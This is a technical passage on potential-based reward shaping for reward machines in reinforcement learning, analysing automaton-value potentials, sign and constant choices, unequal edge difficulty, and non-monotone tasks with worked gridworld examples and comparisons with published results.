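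2. In the small MDP from which v* comes, an agent may choose any label at every step. It could choose this same sequence. The machine is deterministic, so it would pass through the same states and output the same rewards.
3. v*(u) is the best discounted return over all label sequences, so the return of this episode is at most v*(u).
4. That holds for every episode the policy can produce, so it holds for their average, and for the average under the best policy, which is V*(s, u).

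The automaton value equals the true value only if the agent can bring about a best sequence of labels with certainty and without delay. For an agent that holds the coffee twenty steps from the office, the true value is about 0.135 and the automaton value is 1.

The proof assumes that value iteration uses the agent's own discount factor. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on agents that must obey safety rules while they learn, computes its automaton potential with a smaller discount, γ' < γ, and the bound can then fail. With γ' = 0.5, the value of u₀ in the coffee machine falls to 0.5, below the 0.6561 that an agent five steps from delivery can obtain (own arithmetic). If any reward can be negative, the proof also assumes that the environment cannot end an episode before the machine does. For example, if the machine gave a reward of −1 at every step, an early end would let the agent avoid negative rewards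 that v* includes.

Under these conditions, shaping a zero-initialised learner with +v* is the same as starting an unshaped learner with every entry at or above its true value. This is called optimistic initialisation, and it drives exploration because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its starting value. The action's entry falls, and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. Wiewiora cites results by Koenig and Simmons showing that, in a deterministic environment with a goal, an agent with optimistic values first reaches the goal in a time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the values start too low, the agent may need exponential time.

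### The coffee machine under both signs

With Φ = −v*, which Toro Icarte and colleagues took over from *LTL and Beyond*, the potentials are −0.9 in u₀, −1 in u₁ and 0 in the terminal states. The shaping rewards for −v* below match the published ones, and those for +v* follow from the same formula (own arithmetic):

| Edge | Task's own reward | Shaping with −v* | Shaping with +v* |
|---|---|---|---|
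| u₀: wait | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| u₀: fetch coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₀: break decoration | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| u₁: wait | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| u₁: deliver | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| u₁: break decoration | 0 | 1 | −1 |

"Wait" covers every step that leaves the automaton state unchanged, including a step in the right direction. The shaping term rewards waiting under −v* and penalizes it under +v*, while fetching the coffee gets a shaping reward of zero under either sign. Using −v* also rewards breaking a decoration, which becomes a problem in tasks with dead ends.

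Toro Icarte and colleagues justify the minus sign by saying that it "encourages the agent to transition towards RM states that correspond to task completion". They note that a waiting agent gets 0.09 per step before it has the coffee and 0.1 afterwards, which they regard as an incentive to collect it. But in the discounted return that incentive is zero. Waiting in u₀ for ever earns 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Fetching the coffee at once and then waiting for ever earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), also 0.9 (own arithmetic). The two returns must be equal because the shaping rewards telescope.

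Camacho and colleagues add that shaping raises the reward for completing the task, here from 1 to 2, and so ensures that the optimal policy still finishes as quickly as possible. But shaping also raises the total reward for standing still with the coffee forever, from 0 to 1, so delivering it immediately is better by 1 with or without shaping.

Early in learning, the two signs do lead to different behaviour. Suppose all entries start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent, in u₀, stands next to the coffee and tries each of the four moves once. With −v*, the three moves that miss the coffee then have entries of 0.045 and the move to the coffee has 0, so the agent prefers the moves that miss. With +v*, the three misses have entries of −0.045 and the move to the coffee still has 0, so the agent goes to the coffee (own arithmetic).

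With the minus sign, the agent can also get stuck for a while stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Each step earns 0.09, and the table entries for those two moves climb towards 0.9. The agent leaves only when a random action takes it elsewhere, and its table can't reflect how much more delivering the coffee is worth until the agent has delivered it.

### Why the minus sign may have worked

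On this reasoning, −v* should have slowed learning, but Toro Icarte and colleagues report that it helped Q-learning in both of their grid worlds. Their starting values may explain this (this is my inference, as is the rest of the argument here). They initialized every table entry to 2 rather than zero, with a discount of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.5 and ε of 0.1.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, a learner with starting values of 2 and shaping from −v* behaves like an unshaped learner with starting values of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 in u₀ and 2 − 1 = 1.0 in u₁. No true value in the coffee task exceeds 0.9 in u₀ or 1 in u₁. Shaping from −v* therefore lowered the effective starting values from twice the largest possible return to that return or just above it, which is still optimistic. The result is similar in any task whose only reward is a final 1, because v* is then at most 1, so 2 − v* is at least v*.

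To see how much this could save, take a cell five steps from the office with the coffee in hand, where the true value is 0.6561. Set the learning rate to 1 for simplicity and update every entry once per round. As long as the inflated values persist, each round multiplies them by 0.9:

| Shaping, all entries starting at 2 | Equivalent unshaped start in u₁ | Rounds until the value is right |
|---|---|---|
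| None | 2 | 11 |
| −v* | 1 | 4 |
| +v* | 3 | 15 |

−v* is the better sign when the tables start at 2, and +v* would have done worse than no shaping. The order is reversed when the tables start at 0.

If this explanation is right, the gain came from the general level of the potential, not from its information about progress. That information is still misleading, since an agent that has just picked up the coffee appears slightly worse off, going from 1.1 in u₀ to 1.0 in u₁. The explanation also implies that an unshaped learner started at 1 instead of 2 should improve about as much as the shaped one did. The published comparison of Q-learning with and without shaping uses a starting value of 2 throughout, so it cannot separate the two effects.

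Two other observations are consistent with this. Shaping worsened Toro Icarte and colleagues' hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each edge of the machine. They were not certain why, but in further experiments shaping could help slightly under some combinations of starting values and bonus settings, so the starting values evidently mattered. The second observation is that −v* did not help with neural networks, whose untrained outputs usually lie near zero. This is weak support, because networks differ from tables in many other ways. For the 2019 experiments, Camacho and colleagues list the discount, the exploration rate and the step size but no starting values.

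Later papers have mostly dropped the minus sign. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried both signs and chose +v* because it also worked and its shaping rewards were easier to interpret. The pseudocode in that thesis starts the tables at zero, which makes +v* the optimistic choice. Parać and colleagues give a higher potential to states closer to acceptance, as do *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) and *RECREG*. In *RECREG*, the potential slightly destabilised learning, so the right sign does not guarantee an improvement.

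### Adding a constant

A change of sign alters two things at once: whether the potential rises or falls along the task, and whether it lies above or below zero. A constant alters only the second. Add c to the potential of every non-terminal state and leave the terminal states at zero. The shaping reward then falls by c(1 − γ) on every ordinary step and by c on the final step. For Φ = v* + c in the coffee task, this gives (own arithmetic; the last column includes the task's own reward of 1):

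| c | Φ(u₀), Φ(u₁) | Wait in u₀ | Fetch coffee | Wait in u₁ | Deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9, 2 | −0.19 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.9, 1 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −1.1, −1 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the agent earns about as much for waiting as it does with −v*. Waiting earns a positive reward whenever the potential is negative, whether the potential rises or falls toward acceptance. Fetching the coffee earns 0.09 more than waiting, and this difference is the same in all four rows because the constant cancels. With −v*, fetching the coffee earns 0.09 less than waiting, whatever constant is added.

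Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which constant suits a given learner. On the first update every entry still has the starting value Q_init, so the target is r' + γQ_init, where r' is the task's own reward plus shaping. The entry rises only if

r' > (1 − γ) Q_init

They want this to hold for steps that raise the potential and to fail for steps that lower it or leave it unchanged. If ordinary steps earn no task reward, their formula for the constant reduces to c = −Q_init. The constant then cancels the starting value, and the shaped learner behaves like an unshaped one that starts at Φ (own derivation). For the 2022 experiments, the formula would give a potential of v* − 2, which is equivalent to starting an unshaped learner at 0.9 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. These values are close to those that −v*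 produced, but they put the two stages in the right order.

For a learner that starts at zero, plain +v* is exactly on the boundary of the rule. Fetching the coffee earns 0, so its entry does not rise, and the agent cannot distinguish that move from one it has never tried. Any c with −0.9 ≤ c < 0 gives fetching and delivering a positive reward, while waiting still earns zero or less (own derivation). However, this shift makes the learner less optimistic. With c = −0.5, the equivalent starting value in u₁ is 0.5, which is too low in cells near the office, so an agent that has found one route there may be slow to look for a shorter one.

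The scale of the potential also matters. The linear potential, the number of states minus the distance, is 2 in u₀ and 3 in u₁. If the terminal potential is zero, as the guarantee requires, the agent's first delivery earns 1 − 3 = −2, while waiting one step in u₁ earns −0.3, so the agent at first learns to stay away from the office (own arithmetic). Müller and Kudenko derive a corresponding limit, under which the potential must stay below 1 if the learner starts at zero and the task gives a reward of 1 at the end.

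Müller and Kudenko's experiments show how sensitive learning can be to the starting values. In the first, an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and the potential was the true optimal value V*, the best guide a potential on states could give. With starting values of −1 or 1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. With 0, it converged fast but took many more steps to settle. A starting value printed in the paper as 0.01 removed that problem. They call this value pessimistic, and their argument requires a value just below zero, so a minus sign is probably missing (own inference).

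A second set of runs, on a grid, used a potential based on the distance to the goal and combined starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with different constants. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent converged within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting value. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant was large, and so was the shaping reward for any step that ended an episode. In some of these runs, the agent then got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

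The effect also appeared with deep Q-networks, which do not store values in a table. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Only two of the constants tested led to a policy that solved the task reliably, and the better one cancels the step penalty.

### Same optimal policy, different learning

The experiments so far used Q-learning or deep Q-learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potentials with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts action probabilities directly. PPO uses a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state. If the critic represented the true value minus Φ, shaping would change nothing, much as in Wiewiora's result, but in practice the critic has to learn that difference from what the agent observes.

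The agent had to cross a grid of 9 by 9 cells in which a line with a single opening blocked the way to the goal. In SimpleCrossing the line was a wall. In LavaCrossing it was lava, which ended the episode without reward. The map changed every episode, and the agent saw only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. Both were scaled to −1 at the start. Khabibullaev and Dandekar fixed their main comparisons and tests in advance and trained 160 agents, ten per condition, for 3 million steps each. The score is the average success rate over training, from 0 to 1:

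| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

The shortest-path potential helped on the lava maps, where unshaped agents mostly failed because they never found the opening. The gain over no shaping was clear with the small view (p = 0.007) and borderline with the large one (p = 0.0499). On the wall maps with the large view, unshaped agents already did so well that shaping could add little. With the small view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002), even though it satisfies the invariance condition.

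For comparison, 20 agents received a bonus for each increase in the straight-line potential and no penalty for a decrease. None learned the task. Their policies looped in almost every episode, like the bicycle in Randløv and Alstrøm's experiment.

With the small view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential also never learned to get past the wall and went round in loops until time ran out. Nobody has yet fully explained this failure. A negative potential rewards waiting, as −v* does in the coffee task, and in these runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential, so that waiting was penalized. Two of ten agents still never learned, and the share of episodes with loops rose from 0.41 to 0.47, so the reward for waiting cannot be the whole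 cause. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the value minus Φ from such a small view, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards in their software plays a part, but they tested neither explanation.

The potential also affected safety during training. Over the first 500,000 steps with the large view, the share of episodes that ended in lava was 22.5 per cent without shaping, 28.9 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With a negative potential and a terminal potential of zero, stepping into lava gives the agent a positive shaping reward. The optimal policy still avoids lava, but an agent does not yet follow that policy while it is learning.

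The study is limited to two small tasks, one PPO configuration and ten runs per condition. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose the test with the added constant after seeing the loops, so they treat it as exploratory.

### When shaping provably saves experience

Theory on the speed of learning is much thinner than theory on invariance. The most detailed analysis comes from Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*. They measure regret, the total amount by which the agent's expected returns fall short of the optimum over all episodes. Their starting point is UCBVI, an algorithm that estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and plans with value iteration. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ at the optimal value and a factor β such that

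V*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s

The modified algorithm, UCBVI-Shaped, scales the exploration bonus by the guess Ṽ, so the agent explores less in states that cannot be worth much. It also caps every estimated value at βṼ, which lets the agent rule out some actions early. One part of the resulting regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. The other part is the ordinary UCBVI bound, which grows with the square root of that number, but it counts only the states that the guess could not rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies to the right, a good guess rules out the left half.

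The automaton value meets the condition with β = 1 because it is never below the true value, but it rules out very little (own inference). The analysis has a fixed time limit and no discount, so the automaton value for the coffee task is 1 if enough steps remain to take the missing edges and 0 otherwise. This excludes only trap states and states in which time has nearly run out. Every other cell has a value of 1, whether it is next to the coffee or at the far end of the building. The agent benefits from smaller bonuses, since they scale with 1 instead of the number of steps in an episode, but a designer could get the same benefit from knowing that the task's total reward never exceeds 1.

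These results also concern an algorithm that uses the guess directly, so they do not show that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of an ordinary Q-learner saves anything. Gupta and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Cheng and colleagues (2021), who use a heuristic to reduce the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead the agent must consider.

An older account, by Laud and DeJong in 2003, better describes what an automaton potential does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* summarises it as saying that shaping helps by shortening the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that is informative about it. When this horizon is short, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical region of the state space instead of the whole. A potential that depends only on the automaton state shortens the horizon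 only to the next edge (own inference). Until the agent reaches that edge, every step earns the same shaping reward regardless of direction, so an agent fifty steps from the coffee can't tell from the shaping reward which way to walk.

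## When automaton edges differ in difficulty: cheaply triggered propositions

Under both the automaton distance and the automaton value, a fifty-step walk to the coffee and a single step into the office each count as one edge. Both measures therefore treat every edge as one step that the agent can take at will.

Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) state a version of this assumption explicitly in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*. Their method, DRL², computes a potential for tasks written as LDBAs. Before the agent has any experience, DRL² assumes that at each step the agent is equally likely to move to any automaton state one edge away. Bagatella and colleagues concede that a transition may take many steps and that some transitions are much harder than others.

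The assumption does little harm if all edges are equally slow. If every edge takes k steps, the true value of a state at distance d is γ^(kd−1), which still rises as d falls. With k = 10, the true value is 0.135 at d = 2 and 0.387 at d = 1, while the automaton values are 0.9 and 1 (own arithmetic). The potential is far too high, but it ranks the states correctly.

The distance ranking can fail when some propositions are easier to trigger than others on the path, meaning that the agent reaches them in fewer steps or is more likely to reach them by accident. Such a proposition may lie next to the starting cell or on a route the agent often takes, or a noisy detector may report it falsely. If the task has only one path, such as "p then q", an easy p leaves the ranking intact, because every successful episode must include p. If there are several paths, the one with the fewest edges may take the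 most steps. A two-edge path is slower than a three-edge path if its average edge takes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the average edge of the three-edge path (own arithmetic).

### A task with two branches

Suppose an agent can complete a task by achieving p and then q, or by achieving r, then s, then t. Achieving p takes 2 steps, and q takes another 200. Each of r, s and t takes 10 steps, whether or not the agent has achieved p. The first branch therefore takes 202 steps and the second takes 30 (own example and arithmetic).

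The automaton has to record progress on both branches, since the agent may begin one and finish the other. It has six unfinished states, and the distance in each is the smaller of the two edge counts:

| Achieved so far | Edges left to q | Edges left to t | d(u) | v*(u) | Fewest steps left | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 30 | 0.047 |
| p | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.047 |
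| r | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.135 |
| p, r | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.135 |
| r, s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.387 |
| p, r, s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.387 |

From the start, achieving p gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. Achieving r gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09, the same as a step that achieves nothing. Yet r almost triples the true value, and p does not change it. The agent gains nothing from p because the 200 steps to q are never worth taking. From the start, that branch has a discounted value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An agent that visits p and then takes the other branch needs 32 steps instead of 30, which lowers its return from 0.0471 to 0.0382.

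After p, the distance is 1 until the task is complete. Each step before the last earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, whether the agent achieves r, s or neither.

### Attraction, masking and the long edge

Early in training, the potential leads the agent to the wrong branch. A learner whose table starts at zero learns to prefer the step onto p to an ordinary step, just as it preferred the step onto the coffee. The linear potential, which is the number of states minus the distance, has a stronger effect. It rises from 5 to 6 at p, which makes the step onto p better than an ordinary step by 0.9 instead of 0.09.

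Under the invariance guarantee, this preference does not last in the limit. Shaping subtracts 0.9 from the return of either route, so the direct route still has the higher return, at −0.853 against −0.862 for the detour. But the agent has to detect a disadvantage of 0.009 for p after initially seeing an advantage of 0.09. It may also have to learn the good branch twice, because a Q-table has separate entries for product states with and without p (own inference). Toro Icarte and colleagues address this repetition with counterfactual experiences. After each real step, the algorithm works out what the same label would have done in every other automaton state and updates those entries too.

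Hierarchical methods lack the guarantee, and an easy first edge can mislead their agents permanently. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on a 41 by 41 grid containing two objects of each type, a, b and c. The task was to visit an a, then a b, then a c. One a was 20 steps from the start and the other 21, but the whole task took 40 steps through the nearer a and 32 through the farther one. The hierarchical agents, which aim only to complete the current edge, went to the nearer a and settled on the longer route.

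Masking results from taking the minimum. If a and b are the numbers of edges left on two branches, then d(u) = min(a, b), and progress on the second branch lowers d(u) only once b falls below a. At the start of the example, a is 2 and b is 3, so achieving r leaves the distance unchanged and achieving s then lowers it. After p, a is 1, so progress on the second branch doesn't lower the distance until t completes the task. The automaton value has the same fault. Here too, the guarantee applies to the final policy, but the agent must learn the best route without intermediate reward.

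Other ways of combining the branches remove part of the problem. For example, distance can be defined as the length of the longest path to acceptance that repeats no state. This is 4 edges at the start and falls by one for each of p, r and s that the agent achieves. The agent then gets credit for r and s, but it gets the same credit for p, so it is still drawn to p.

DRL² averages over the branches. If the agent can always still complete the task, DRL² adds an imaginary failure state one edge away from every other state. The value of an automaton state is then proportional to the chance that a random walk over the automaton reaches acceptance before failure. If only one proposition can become true at a time, this chance is 5/18 at the start, 1/3 after r and 1/2 after p (own arithmetic). Achieving r now earns some credit, though less than achieving p. But after p, the chance stays at 1/2 as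 the agent achieves r and s, so the masking is as complete as before.

A single long edge slows the agent even when there is no second branch, because the shaping reward gives no direction along an edge. The time a random search takes grows faster than the distance. In a corridor with a wall behind the agent, a random walk takes on average n(n + 1) steps to reach a cell n steps away. That is 6 steps for p, 110 for r and 40,200 for q (own arithmetic). Bagatella and colleagues list as a limitation of DRL² that the potential can't help if the agent's exploration never triggers a transition. The invariance guarantee doesn't help either, since the shaping reward doesn't favour any wrong policy here.

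### Switching a proposition on and off

If a proposition is cheap and reversible, one might expect the agent to trigger it again and again. Suppose the task is to enter an archive with the light already on, and the switch is next to the agent. The automaton is in u₀ while the light is off and in u₁ while it is on, with potentials of 0.9 and 1. The two steps of a cycle earn the following (own arithmetic):

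- Switching on: 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0
- Switching off: 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19

The discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × (−0.19) = −0.171. Waiting two steps in the dark earns −0.09 + 0.9 × (−0.09), also −0.171. Any loop of k steps that starts and ends in u earns −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(u), regardless of the states in between. With the potential −v*, the cycle and waiting both earn +0.171. Under potential-based shaping, the agent therefore never earns more from toggling than from standing still.

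A fixed bonus for switching on is different because switching off does not take it back. Let the bonus be b, the reward for finishing R, and the archive n steps away from an agent whose light is on. One more cycle of off and on earns γb and delays the finish by two steps, so it is profitable if

b > γ^(n−2) (1 − γ²) R

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 0.21 if the archive is one step away, 0.029 at 20 steps and about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 200 steps (own derivation). A smaller bonus is enough to keep the agent at the switch when the edge after the easy one is harder. If the agent also earns the bonus for switching off, the limit for an archive one step away falls to (1 − γ)R = 0.1.

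Levina and colleagues derived the same two limits for a bonus on every step that reduces the distance to a target. With one target, the limit is 0.21, because the agent can step back and forth and collect the bonus on every second step. With two targets in opposite corners, the limit is 0.1, because every step brings the agent closer to one of them and earns the bonus. In their experiments, agents given a bonus of 0.1 and a final reward of 1,000 found the shortest paths. Levina and colleagues consider the need to choose these numbers carefully a drawback.

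They also tested a reward equal to minus the distance to the current target. The agent found a shortest path only after they raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets in sequence, and to 100,000 for three. They leave the explanation to future work, but differences in difficulty between edges may explain why such large rewards were needed (own inference). When the agent reaches a, the current target becomes b and the penalty jumps. If b is 20 steps from a, the agent loses about 101 in discounted penalties by stepping onto a and walking to b, but only about 15 by moving back and forth beside a forever.

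### Bonuses for automaton transitions

Researchers currently use bonuses of this kind. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the automaton ranks pairs of trajectories and the agent learns a reward function from the rankings. One baseline in the paper gives +1 for each automaton transition that completes a subgoal and −0.1 for any other step. Another is a reward machine that gives +1 per forward transition according to the main text, but the appendix lists +5 per transition, −1 for attempting a subgoal out of order and +10 at the end.

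In the archive task, the first of these baselines would fail completely. An agent that switches the light on and off forever earns (1 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.8, while one that switches it on and enters the archive on the next step earns only 1.9. The larger final reward in the appendix would not help, because endless switching would earn at least 20 and finishing at most about 18 (own arithmetic).

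Most of the paper's tasks have no such cycle. In Iron Sword Quest, the subgoals form a single sequence. In Dungeon Quest and Building Bridge, the agent keeps the items it collects, so it can't earn the same bonus twice (own inference). The exception may be Blind Craftsman, which Alinejad and colleagues describe as having potential loops. In that task, the agent alternates between gathering wood and visiting a factory until it has made three tools, then goes home.

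Whether the agent can exploit this loop depends on whether the automaton or the environment counts the tools. If the automaton counts them, each factory visit leads to a new automaton state, and the rewards end after the third tool. If the environment counts them, the automaton returns to the same state after every visit, and the agent can keep earning +1 for wood and +1 for the factory. If the wood and the factory are three steps apart, endless trips between them earn about 2.3, while going home over the same distance earns 0.62 once (own example).

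The ranking method has a similar weakness. One of its scores sums a value for every automaton transition in a trajectory, so repeating a valuable transition raises the score each time (own inference). Alinejad and colleagues checked the score on 200 trajectories from Dungeon Quest and found that it correlated strongly with the reward the agent collected (r = 0.87) and the number of subgoals the agent achieved (ρ = 0.92). That test could not reveal the weakness because Dungeon Quest has no loop that lets the agent repeat a valuable transition.

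A bonus per transition can change the best policy even without a cycle. In the two-branch task, with a reward of +1 per transition and −0.1 on other steps, the direct route earns −0.33 and the detour through p earns 0.53 (own arithmetic). The agent would learn to take the detour, and more training would not change that. With potential-based shaping, the direct route remains best.

Rewarding the agent only once for each automaton state prevents endless toggling but not the detour. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (Cai, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) uses such a scheme for tasks in which the agent has to keep visiting several sets of accepting states forever. Apart from the initial state and dead ends, every automaton state has the same positive potential, whatever its distance or difficulty, until the agent visits it. Its potential then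 drops to 0 and stays there until the agent has visited all the accepting sets and a new round begins.

The invariance theorem that Cai and colleagues cite does not seem to cover their scheme (own inference). In their worked example, a state has its full potential when the agent arrives and 0 when it leaves, so the two terms do not cancel and the agent in effect receives a bonus for each first visit. In the two-branch task with a final reward of 1, any first-visit bonus above about 0.011 makes the detour through p the best policy (own arithmetic).

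Alinejad and colleagues' method also outperformed a potential-based baseline. Their printed formula sets the potential equal to the distance to acceptance, although they write that the potential should be higher near acceptance. With that formula, moving from distance 3 to distance 2 earns 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2, which is worse than the −0.3 earned by waiting. If the code follows the formula, the comparison is weak evidence against automaton potentials in general (own inference).

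### When a crude signal beats none

A defender of automaton distance can reply that an agent with no intermediate reward usually does even worse. How strong this reply is depends on how the difficulty is spread over the edges. Suppose a task has three edges in a row, and an exploring agent that reaches the start of an edge completes it in one episode out of ten. Without shaping, the agent needs 1,000 episodes on average to complete all three in the same episode. If shaping lets it keep completing each edge after the first success, it needs about 30. For a task with two edges, with chances of 0.9 and 0.001, the averages are about 1,111 episodes without shaping and 1,001 with it (own example). Shaping saves 97 per cent of the episodes in the first task but only 10 per cent in the second, although the two are about equally hard without it.

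Bagatella and colleagues' tabular experiments resemble the favourable case. In one, an agent had 70 steps to visit a row of 7-by-7-cell zones in order. DRL² explored more efficiently than plain Q-learning as the number and size of the zones grew. The zones lay side by side, so the edges differed little in length (own inference). With the zones closer to the start, plain Q-learning also solved the task, though more slowly.

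They also tested whether accurate information would work better than assuming equal probabilities. One variant computed the potential only from transitions the agent had made, and it generally performed poorly. Such a potential is zero everywhere until the agent has visited an accepting state, however accurate the counts. The assumption of equal probabilities, though unrealistic, was more useful because it gave each automaton state a different value from the start.

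"No shaping" is a weak baseline, though. In another test, Bagatella and colleagues replaced the task's reward of 0 or 1 with −1 or 1, which penalized every step outside an accepting state. Because the Q-table started at zero, the penalty drove the agent toward actions it had not yet tried, and this alone matched DRL² on the simpler tasks. On a harder task, which required visiting zones in a repeating circuit, the penalty did worse than plain Q-learning. Part of what a potential achieves in an easy task may therefore come from optimism about untried actions rather than from the automaton.

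The same test applies to the two-branch task. Under v*, a learner that starts at zero is optimistic, which may well make it faster than an unshaped one. But a constant potential of 1 in every unfinished state would make the learner at least as optimistic, with a shaping reward of −0.1 on every step before the last, and would not favour p (own inference). Here the differences in automaton distance make the potential worse than a constant.

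## Tasks in which progress must be undone

In some tasks, the agent has to increase its automaton distance before it can finish, for example by putting down something it will need again later. The potential then falls even though the agent is acting correctly. Edges of unequal length make the distance a poor estimate of the remaining work, but they don't force the agent to increase it.

### A definition that needs the environment

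Suppose a robot with a single gripper is holding a parcel that it must deliver to an address behind a locked door. The key hangs on the wall. The robot can carry the key on its belt, but it needs an empty gripper to take it. The shortest solution has four steps: put the parcel down, take the key, pick the parcel up and deliver it (own example).

The automaton reads two propositions, "holding" and "delivered", and counts a delivery only if the robot was holding the parcel one step earlier. The distance is therefore 1 while the robot holds the parcel and 2 while it does not. The automaton does not track the key or the door.

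A task is non-monotone if every route the environment permits from the start to acceptance includes a step that raises d(u), and monotone if at least one permitted route has no such step. The parcel task is non-monotone because the robot has to go from distance 1 to distance 2 to get the key. If the door were unlocked, or the robot had a second gripper, the task would be monotone with the same automaton.

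A designer can tell from the automaton alone that a task is monotone only if no edge leads to a larger finite distance. Even when a task is monotone, the easiest way to complete it may involve an increase in distance. Suppose that a corridor also leads around the locked door, and the robot can deliver the parcel that way in 30 steps without putting it down. The task is then monotone, but the best policy still fetches the key, because that route has a return of 0.729 and the corridor has a return of only 0.047 (own arithmetic).

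### What the distance does in four kinds of task

The form of a specification determines whether its distance can rise. These examples assume that only one thing happens per step (own arithmetic):

| Kind of specification | Example | Distance along a successful route |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals recorded permanently | Collect key A and key B | 2, 1, 0 |
| Subgoals that can be lost | Deliver a parcel from the gripper | 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
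| Obligations opened by a request | Take the milk, and close the fridge after any opening | 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| Conditions required at the same instant | Build a tower of three blocks | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

The two-key task, "eventually key A, and eventually key B", comes from *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026). Once the agent has picked up key A, the first half of the formula is true whatever happens later. The distance cannot rise, because any sequence of labels that completes the task with both keys missing also completes it with one missing (own derivation). But the automaton doesn't register a later loss, so an agent that drops key A on its way to key B still completes the task.

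The parcel automaton does register a loss, so its distance to acceptance can rise. The potential may also fall when the agent has lost nothing, if its sensors are unreliable and it averages the potential over the automaton states it might be in, as in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. If a faulty detector cut the probability of "holding" from 1 to 0.5, the average of v* would fall from 1 to 0.95, and the step would earn −0.145 instead of −0.1 (own arithmetic).

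Formulas of the form "whenever p, later q" create obligations. Camacho and colleagues give the example of an electric vehicle that earns a reward for always recharging after a trip. Before the first trip, the vehicle has no obligation to meet, so the automaton is in an accepting state with distance 0. Setting off raises the distance to 1. If the vehicle earns its other rewards from making trips, a potential based on this distance treats every departure as a setback (own inference).

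Another of their examples is a robot that opens a refrigerator, removes an item and closes the door. If the formula lists these three events in order, the distance falls from 3 to 0. If it instead requires the robot to take the milk, and to close the fridge after any opening, the distance starts at 1, because the automaton does not track where the milk is. Opening the fridge then raises the distance to 2, because the robot must now close the door and still has to take the milk. If the milk were on the table, the same formula would give a monotone task (own example). In tasks without end, the distance also rises at the start of each new round, but in that case the agent has just succeeded.

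The last row of the table is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman used in the 1970s to expose a weakness in the planning programs of the time. Block C starts on block A, with block B beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. This can be done in three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. A planner that finishes one half of the goal before turning to the other has to undo its work. If it starts by putting A on B, it must take A off again to move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A is underneath both blocks, and it must take B off again to reach A.

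The goal can be written as the formula "eventually, A is on B and B is on C at the same time". Its automaton has one unfinished state, at distance 1, and leaves it only on the last move. The distance never rises, so the task is monotone, but every move before the last gets the same shaping reward, −0.1 under v*, whether or not it makes progress toward the goal.

A designer might therefore count the unmet conditions instead. Moving B onto C first reduces that count from 2 to 1, whereas the correct first move, C to the table, leaves it at 2. Starting with B leads to a solution of five moves instead of three. Writing the goal as two separate "eventually" clauses would not help either, because the agent could satisfy them at different times without ever building the tower (own example).

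### The parcel and the key

Under Φ = v*, the potential is 1 while the robot holds the parcel and 0.9 while it does not. The next table compares the four-step solution with holding on to the parcel (own arithmetic):

| Step | Shaping reward F | F discounted to the start | Holding on instead, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the parcel down | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.190 | −0.100 |
| Take the key | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.081 | −0.090 |
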